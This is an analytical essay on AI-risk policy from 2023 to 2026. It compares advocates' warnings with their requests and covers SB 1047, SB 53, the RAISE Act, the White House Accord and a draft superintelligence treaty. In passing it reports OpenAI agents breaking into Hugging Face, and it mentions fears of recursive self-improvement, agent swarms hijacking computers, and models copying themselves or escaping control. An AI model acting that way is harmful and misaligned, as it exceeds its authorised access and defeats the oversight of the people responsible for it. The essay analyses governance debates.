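Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not deceive people or act in the world in any coherent way, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for research, but it is weaker against the letter's other purpose, giving lawmakers time. California's first law on the most advanced models took effect almost three years after the letter.

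In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a shorter but more demanding request. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement didn't specify a treaty, an enforcing body, a compute threshold or who would decide whether scientists agreed. People as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed it.

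The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI across the industry. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The request doesn't fit any of the five steps, because it would restrict nobody until a government decided to use the tools.

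People with very different views signed the joint letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. A joint letter can go only as far as all its signatories will accept, so it is a poor guide to how much any one of them fears or wants.

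Soares, who thinks advocates should state the danger plainly, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". It opens with the statement that AI could help create a better future "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares translated this as a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance or a more than 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and added that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it that way. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was weak but defended the letter as close to the most its organisers could say while keeping its signatories. Both can be right. A newcomer to the subject would not learn from the letter that some signatories fear AI could kill everyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

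Andrew Trask counted 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of the people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). Most employees did not sign, though many may never have seen the letter or may work far from AI research. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, which would make the percentages a poor measure of staff opinion. By early August the list had reached 1,376 names, according to Berliner Zeitung (2026).

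### Two chief executives, 2023 to 2026

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he was clearer about what he wanted than about what he feared. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, said Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". But he had asked for a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards that included testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

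By 2025 Altman was asking for less regulation. That May he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, The Washington Post reported. The Hugging Face break-in led him to ask for more again. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on superintelligence in an essay in which they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

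Amodei's requests shrank and grew in much the same way. In July 2023 he told the Senate that future models, like cars or aeroplanes, should have to pass safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before release. By January 2026 he thought the right place to start was a law requiring transparency. He paired this small request with a strong warning, and complained that much of the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In June 2026 he returned to asking for approval before release, with tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

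The companies' requests shrank after 2023 and then recovered, so a record that begins in 2025 shows only quick growth. Two explanations fit the low point. One is that a proposal for licences would have had little chance in Congress, which spent part of 2025 considering whether to stop states from regulating AI at all, a move Amodei publicly opposed. The other is that both companies were becoming much larger and had more to lose from strict rules. The dates don't help to choose between these explanations, because both changes happened at once.

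### What the autumn proposals would change

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and he feared that it could advance faster than people could understand the results. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He wrote that in six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

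Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators at once, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help, since competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

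The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that passing laws takes time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China.

In November, Anthropic's CEO set out what a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, after federal legislation had largely stalled.

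The speed limit is the easiest part to measure. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and said the wait could grow. If a hypothetical company finished a model every three months and the wait delayed everything after it, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 15 per cent, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 67 to 100 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

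thezvi doubts that the other parts have teeth. The major laboratories already test their models before release, Mowshowitz points out, and a law would need to specify what happens when a test goes badly. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

Campaigners asked for harsher measures, and sooner. In the week of the UN General Assembly in September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. A day later Aguirre welcomed such calls but said every country must "immediately implement and enforce" four measures. He wanted licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant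 harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and a ban from national markets for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Turner's list falls between the two. At a conference in India in October, he called for independent auditors, mandatory reports of possible loss-of-control incidents, monitoring of large-scale computing and licences for major training runs. He wanted to slow only the largest runs, so that smaller laboratories and start-ups could carry on. He described his one-in-three figure as an intuitive judgement rather than the output of a model, and remained optimistic that scientists could make AI trustworthy. Few speakers in the table gave both a number and a detailed ask, so Turner's position is easier to test for consistency than most.

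### The laws that passed, and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

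Developers also have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

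SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, but it lets the company decide how much danger is acceptable. A developer could publish a framework that tolerated a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, follow it, and comply with the law. It could also weaken the framework later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a company can be fined for breaking its promises, it has a reason to promise regulators less than it promises the public. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

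New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The final version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its sponsors had asked for a ban on unreasonably risky releases and got a disclosure rule, so the text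 of a finished law can be a poor record of what its supporters wanted.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the Accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Ranked by size, it is an audit measure, one step above SB 53. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could drop its auditor without being fined, while one that failed to report an incident in California could face a fine. Advocates who compare measures by size alone will miss this difference.

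### Company warnings and company lobbying

In September 2022, eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing for lighter treatment under the draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023) published the documents in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The paper argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

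These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for systems above a certain level of capability and GPT-3 was well below it. But together the two requests would have spared the products OpenAI was selling and put the heaviest rules on systems nobody had built. A listener may fairly count that as evidence of self-interest.

Brockman's conduct is harder to reconcile with his words. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal named him among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules it considers excessive. The group soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, and someone could dislike one state's bill while wanting strong national rules. Still, he helped fund a campaign against the bill's sponsor, and in November 2026 he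 put his name to an essay asking for limits on superintelligence, which would go much further than the RAISE Act.

A call for national rules may be a large or a small ask, depending on whether the rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei said a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave existing liability for harm intact. Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings more closely than OpenAI's has, since Anthropic supported SB 53. But its October draft bill, with the 50-death threshold, would give the government much narrower powers than Amodei has described in his essays.

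The biggest companies have mostly played down the danger of extinction, which suggests that extinction talk is not a marketing device for the whole industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI with general human abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that such tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the workings of AI to those of a microwave oven. Musk was the main exception. Altman softened his warnings as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and the only specific downside he named in a 2024 essay about the AI age was disruption to jobs.

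This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan, but it doesn't clear individual companies. Warnings of a world-changing danger could help a young laboratory attract researchers and investors while doing nothing for a firm that sells office software. Most of these remarks also came before the break-ins of 2026, after which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal.

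### Companies, employees and campaign groups

These groups differ most clearly in the conditions they attach. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an international coalition, led by the United States, that would set binding rules, and said they would slow their own development under such rules. Berliner Zeitung attributes the condition to competition, since a company that slows down alone loses customers, money and staff to the others. The promise commits them to nothing unless governments act. The employees asked governments to build the tools that would let the companies keep that promise. Aguirre attached no such condition and told each country to act now. Companies and campaigners both want limits on recursive self-improvement, and they disagree mainly about whether anyone should move first.

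Whether requests have grown since 2023 depends on whose are counted. They grow rapidly if the table leaves out the Future of Life Institute and starts in 2025. If the table includes Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which already called for a worldwide shutdown, the largest request on record has hardly changed in three and a half years. The institute asked first for a pause, then for a prohibition, and then for a set of licences, liabilities and a partial halt, so its requests have not grown steadily. A table of well-known speakers also omits people who warned of extinction and asked for nothing, and they may be the majority.

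The documents are not enough to establish anyone's motive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes interpretations of Amodei's September essay ranging from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share listing to a proposal that fell far short of stopping a dangerous technology. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A better test of motive is whether Anthropic lengthens its 14-day wait while its competitors have none, because it would then be giving up some of its lead to do what it asks of others.

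## Why some advocates ask for modest rules, and why critics doubt them

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an attack on people who shared their fear of AI. While arguing for a pause, they kept meeting safety researchers, investors and politicians who reasoned in much the same way. These people said it would be great if development stopped, but it won't, so they would ask for something that could happen. They thought that mentioning a stop would hurt their credibility when they made the smaller request, so they would choose their words carefully and avoid outright lies.

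Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because they think anyone who knowingly misleads others by hiding a belief is a liar, whatever the motive. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or stop when its models reach certain levels of danger. They complained that safety researchers praised these policies loudly but said much more quietly, if at all, that in a saner world all progress towards human-level AI would stop. Amodei could then present a moratorium as the extreme option, and Leahy and Alfour kept hearing that they were a minority even among people worried about AI. They accused Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the policies, of "the loudest silence".

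One reader objected that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and this is dishonest only if he hides his preference for $20. The reader also thought "mislead" would be a fairer word than "lie" for keeping quiet. He is right on both points, but Leahy and Alfour were complaining about people who did hide what they would have preferred.

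### What a hidden worry sounds like

Soares focuses more on how audiences react. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was the bigger worry, and that it could start within three years.

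One dinner with an unnamed official is thin evidence, and Soares admits that he can't share the details of such conversations. He argues the point more fully in his replies to readers. He says people who fear superintelligence often talk about biological weapons because they expect listeners to be more receptive, and he thinks they are frequently wrong. They also lose the chance to discuss what frightens them, confuse listeners who are trying to understand the problem, and set off what he calls people's "bullshit detectors".

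Soares offers a useful way to tell a tactic from a conviction, which is to ask what advocates would want if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that the people who now talk about biological weapons would no longer want to deal with those first. The same test works for policy asks. If an advocate would still want only a disclosure rule after everyone had accepted his view of the danger, he believes that rule is the right remedy. If he would immediately ask for a ban, he is asking for disclosure as a tactic, and listeners who suspect this are right.

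Alfour returned to the subject in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). By then he had designed ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers directly about extinction and binding rules, although experts had warned him that politicians were not ready to hear it. He argues that the AI safety community keeps inventing respectable alternatives to speaking plainly about both. A researcher can join an AI company's safety team, a policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a donor can fund either. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible but objects to the pattern. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at Soares's institute, has a related complaint about the ties between Anthropic and effective altruism, the charitable movement that paid for much early AI safety work. Bensinger still thinks the movement has probably reduced the danger on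 balance.

Alfour's readers pointed out that he accused others of evasion without showing that his own approach worked better. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and shared ControlAI's fears, also thought that its earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the harm, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, but he wrote in his essay that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding going. So even ControlAI, which now insists on candour, once chose an easier subject.

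Critics can also extend the charge of insincerity indefinitely. In a comment on Soares's essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who warn of extinction but won't call AI developers evil look like hypocrites. Others replied that developers might be committing an atrocity without being evil people. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said he believed his work reduced the danger, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25 per cent. If people who warn of extinction must ask for a ban, denounce their friends and leave their jobs to prove they are sincere, nearly everyone will fail, and we will learn little about what any of them believe.

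### Jack Clark and David Sacks

Sceptics about extinction suspect instead that advocates use the fear to win support for the rules. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, quotes him as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. His request was much milder. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

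David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's chief AI adviser, responded a day later. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. California had adopted SB 53 two weeks earlier. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Amodei published a rebuttal claiming common ground with Vice President Vance, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

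Anthropic could not have satisfied both Soares and Sacks. If Clark had asked for licences, Soares would have had less reason to distrust him, but Sacks would have had a better case for alleging regulatory capture. Licences are the classic tool of capture because an established company can afford the lawyers and a newcomer may not be able to. Disclosure rules are poorly suited to capture, especially SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. A worldwide ban would serve Anthropic even less, since the company would lose its main business.

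Sacks's argument is stronger as a worry about where state laws lead. Fifty states could each write a different reporting rule, and a small company might spend a far larger share of its income on complying than Anthropic would. Large companies would also have more influence over how officials applied the rules. This argument is about the effects of regulation, so it would hold even if Clark were entirely sincere. Sacks's own career was in financing start-ups, so anyone who discounts arguments because of the interests behind them has to discount his as well.

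### SB 1047, from draft to veto

Both kinds of critic had already encountered each other in the debate over SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters, traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who hadn't known that states had senators. She worked out what to say in the car on the way to Wiener's office. A few months later, she learned that he had taken what she said seriously and was thinking about how to help.

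The bill covered models above the same compute threshold as SB 53, and later versions added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. *On the Proposed California SB 1047* quotes the early text of the strongest clause, which required a developer to hold back a model "if there remains an unreasonable risk" of someone using it to cause such harm. Later versions also required yearly outside audits, a yearly statement of compliance and prompt reports of safety incidents.

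SB 1047 falls between audit and approval on the five-step scale. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, but releasing an unreasonably dangerous one would have been illegal. Soares's phrase about annual safety reports leaves out this prohibition and the shutdown requirement.

Wiener's tougher early drafts would have set up a state office to oversee frontier models, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties for careless practices before anyone was harmed. In August 2024, after companies including Anthropic had criticised the bill, he accepted amendments that dropped the office and the perjury clause and largely confined penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, rather than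 give "reasonable assurance" that it would not occur. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI still opposed SB 1047. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* complains that the company took four pages to make one criticism, that Congress should handle the matter. The piece agrees that a federal law would be better but, citing realism about Congress, supports California going ahead.

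Other opponents still did not see the bill as mild after it was amended. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball called it "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy". He regarded even a light attack as radical and questioned whether it would be the last. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047* feared that courts could stretch the bill's reference to "other grave harms", giving one state a veto over every frontier model in the country. He would have objected in the same way to a Texas law. The Economist dismissed belief in catastrophe as "quasi-religious" and called for rules on more ordinary harms.

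The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that it would therefore miss small models in dangerous settings and impose strict standards on large models doing harmless work, while giving the public a false sense of security.

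### Two explanations of the veto

Soares blamed the bill's mildness for its failure, while his friend who helped draft it thought it had been slightly too strong. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. He didn't think the AI companies and venture capitalists would have, and their lobbying had probably persuaded Newsom.

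Soares replied that he had never wanted the same bill with a few more restrictions. He had advised the drafters to say openly that they were responding to "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders", and to shape the provisions around that danger. He recalled telling them that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he warned that he might be remembering his advice too favorably. So he and Shlegeris hardly disagree about whether a bolder bill would have become law.

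They disagree about what the actual bill did while it was under consideration. Soares puts its effect "somewhere between neutral and quite bad", because it encouraged people to think that annual reports could more or less deal with the problem and suggested that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously. Shlegeris thinks the law would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, though by much less than he wants. Another reader would have preferred no bill to a mild one that failed.

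Soares published his essay in the summer of 2025, and a few months later his friend's view gained some support when Newsom signed SB 53, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The same senator had written both bills, but the second left out the release duty, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Other changes may also have affected the outcome, because Newsom had commissioned a report from experts in the meantime and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Still, this is the closest California has come to a test of the friend's view.

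The claim that mild wording hid the danger has less support. The Economist mocked the fear of catastrophe, so it had noticed it, and Newsom's message addressed catastrophe directly. Soares makes a narrower point that is better supported. The bill alluded only faintly to human extinction, so legislators and lobbyists could oppose it without saying whether they thought extinction was possible. A bill that stated the danger would have made at least some of them answer, though the answers might have been unwelcome.

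The right advice may also have changed with time. A reader who had worked on a report for the government said he met fierce resistance in 2023 to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (AI with general human abilities). By 2025, he thought honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted. Soares's friend similarly cautioned that frankness working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023.

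### A law that can pass now

Advocates most often ask for modest rules because such requests can succeed. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the fight over the bill was a moment when "small interventions could have outsized effects". One of his readers wrote that first efforts generally suck, and expected attempts to improve the bill mostly to fail. But he still wanted California to pass it so that the next version could "build upon it and suck less", and because he thought humanity needed practice at responding to the threat.

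This reader clearly did not think SB 1047 was enough. He acknowledged that he was asking for little, which answers the charge of insincerity. Whether he was right depends on how passing one law affects the chances of passing later ones, a question raised by a commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. The commenter thought this mattered more than the bill's contents, since the bill itself would help only a little.

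Supporters and opponents both tended to assume that a small law leads to a bigger one, which is why Ball was worried. The early record is less encouraging to supporters, since New York cut its RAISE Act down to match California's law instead of going further. Hochul might have insisted on cuts anyway, and one example doesn't establish a pattern, but advocates who call a modest law a first step should be able to explain how it makes the next one easier to pass.

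### Uncertainty, and the fear of a bad halt

Uncertainty about the size of the risk is a weaker reason for modest requests than it seems. Soares thinks advocates dwell on whether the chance of disaster is 25 or 90 per cent, and end up telling officials only that they are unsure. He thinks they could instead say that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. Shlegeris doubts that many people make this mistake, and thinks those who sound unsure do so mostly because they expect their opinion to be unwelcome. If he is right, uncertainty is not their main reason for holding back, so they can't use it as a defence.

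The reader who feared that a movement to stop AI could make matters worse had a better reason. He compared such a movement to the Iranian left under the Shah. Its members were confident that the regime was ridiculous and had to end. They were right in a sense, but what followed depended on how it ended. He wouldn't call for a stop without saying what kind he wanted.

Supporters of SB 1047 had already seen how much such details matter. One contributor to the discussion under *Thoughts on SB 1047* became less sure of the bill when he noticed that developers behind the frontier could not simply claim an exemption before they started training, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm. A worldwide halt would give its drafters far more to get wrong than a law covering a few companies in one state.

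Someone could sincerely believe in the danger and still oppose a halt because they fear it would be done badly. But that fear is a reason to describe a good halt, and people often use it to avoid the subject. Another reader noticed that many people in the field privately wish AI development would stop but worry about harmful ways of stopping it, and then tell outsiders that stopping is naive, so outsiders never hear the wish. The reader who made the Iranian comparison admitted that he had sometimes done this, and said he was now trying to say more consistently that he wished people wouldn't build the technology.

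He would not call the risk "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management", because he didn't think such standards applied to the future of humanity. He said that applying them would be as silly as using them to decide whether Britain or America should join the Second World War. This seems too generous to the developers. A country deciding whether to enter a war may face disaster either way, whereas most of the people AI might kill have never had a say in whether anyone should build it.

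### Collecting evidence first

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) makes the fullest case for starting with disclosure. He argues that rules have costs and can backfire, particularly when nobody yet knows which dangers will turn out to be real. Information disclosed under a transparency law would show over time how likely and how serious those dangers are, so legislators could aim later rules precisely at the real ones and do less damage elsewhere. He accepts that much stronger action may become necessary, and thinks legislators should pass strong rules if the evidence of danger is strong.

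On this view, he asks only for disclosure because of what he believes about the danger and about lawmaking, so the modest request doesn't show that his warning is insincere. The argument's weakness is the quality of the evidence that disclosure would produce. Under SB 53 companies assess their own risks, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The argument also assumes that warning signs will be clear enough and early enough for legislators to act on. Soares fears a system that is harmless until it is too capable to stop, and legislators might learn very little about that danger from small accidents.

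Amodei's later conduct counts in his favour. Within five months he was asking for a government power to block models, as his January argument implied he should if the evidence got worse. Someone using the need for evidence as an excuse could have kept saying there wasn't enough. An advocate can strengthen this position by saying in advance what evidence he would consider enough, so that others can hold him to it.

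### Keeping quiet to stay credible

The reasoning Leahy and Alfour kept hearing supports the charge that these advocates mislead their audience. An advocate who wants a ban but asks for disclosure, and hides his real aim to avoid looking extreme, gives his audience a false picture of his views. His warning may still be sincere, but a listener who senses that he is holding something back can't tell what it is, and may conclude that he doesn't mean the warning.

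People usually justify the silence by its results, which depend on the chance of exposure. Suppose that a disclosure bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing if its sponsors say nothing about a ban, and a 55 per cent chance if they say openly that they would like one. If they keep quiet and an opponent finds out, the chance falls to 40 per cent, because they now look sly as well as extreme. Silence is then worse if the chance of exposure is above one in four. For many of these advocates exposure is almost certain, since they have signed public statements or argued about the end of the world for years on open forums. Ball, for example, didn't need a leak to suspect that SB 1047 was only the beginning.

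Silence makes more sense for someone with no public record, or when a frank remark would lose much more than five points. It might also suit a legislator whose colleagues have many different reasons for supporting a bill. Soares himself praised Wiener for wanting to deal with dangers short of extinction.

### Asking for less and saying so

Leahy and Alfour said their opponents could easily prove them wrong by writing publicly that in a saner world development would stop. Christiano did roughly this in October 2023. He wrote that rapid AI development carried a very large risk, and that a world united on reducing it could do much better with a long, enforced, global pause that also covered the production of some computer hardware. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought a pause in the West alone might do harm, because developers elsewhere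 would continue and the West would later catch up faster with more hardware. He therefore supported responsible scaling policies. He also wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be imposing safety requirements that would often slow or temporarily halt development.

Christiano's position meets the condition in the minimum-wage example, because he named both his first choice and his second. He also explained why he expected to get only the second. A listener can dispute his judgement of what is possible, but has little reason to think he doesn't mean the warning.

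Leahy and Alfour could still object that companies repeated the second half and ignored the first. Part of their complaint was that researchers had been much more vocal in praising the policies than in wishing for a stop, and a single post on a specialist forum does little to change that. If an advocate testifies to a committee for a disclosure rule but has mentioned his preference for a pause only on a blog, he has met the standard for honesty, but his honesty helps the committee very little.

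Soares suggests wording for the same conversation. The advocate states his own beliefs, adds that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offers to work together "in areas where our interests overlap". Another of Soares's readers compared this to climate campaigning, where someone can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar panels. Voters who reject the first demand may well accept the second, and few people accuse campaigners who support the subsidies of not believing in climate change.

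Shlegeris's objection to a stronger bill is weaker here, since the bill's text stays the same. Opponents could still quote the sponsors' larger hopes against them, and some legislators might then vote no. Shlegeris advised stating concerns plainly while acknowledging which parts might not be obvious to the audience. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff, and he adjusts his tone accordingly.

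A newcomer to the forum suggested starting with jobs and deepfakes, which people can already see, and moving on to extinction once they were listening. An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, had begun with the same theory and tried it. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and gained no recruits. Its media campaigns about copyright also attracted little notice.

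The organiser now wants the group to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about smaller matters. The organiser could not say why the earlier approach had failed, though artists worried about copyright may have been the wrong audience. When PauseAI demonstrated against Google DeepMind for what it saw as breaking safety commitments from a summit in Seoul, the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all explained that the broken promises mattered because AI could kill everyone. The protesters asked the company only to keep its word, but they made their larger fear clear.

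## Why other advocates ask for a treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, published the full text of a treaty against superintelligence. A month earlier, the Statement on Superintelligence had called for a prohibition without describing one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a prohibition in the fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, including the notice a country must give before it moves its computer chips. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

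### What the draft treaty would forbid

The main limits apply to training, measured in FLOP, and to the chips used for it. The draft counts chips in units of the H100, a processor Nvidia sells for AI work. *Post-training* means further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at following instructions.

| Limit | What happens above it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP of training | Developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
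| 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an older model | Prohibition | A tenth of the limit for a new model |
| 10^24 FLOP of training | Prohibition | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Computing power of 16 H100s in one cluster | Owners must move the chips to a monitored site | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025 |

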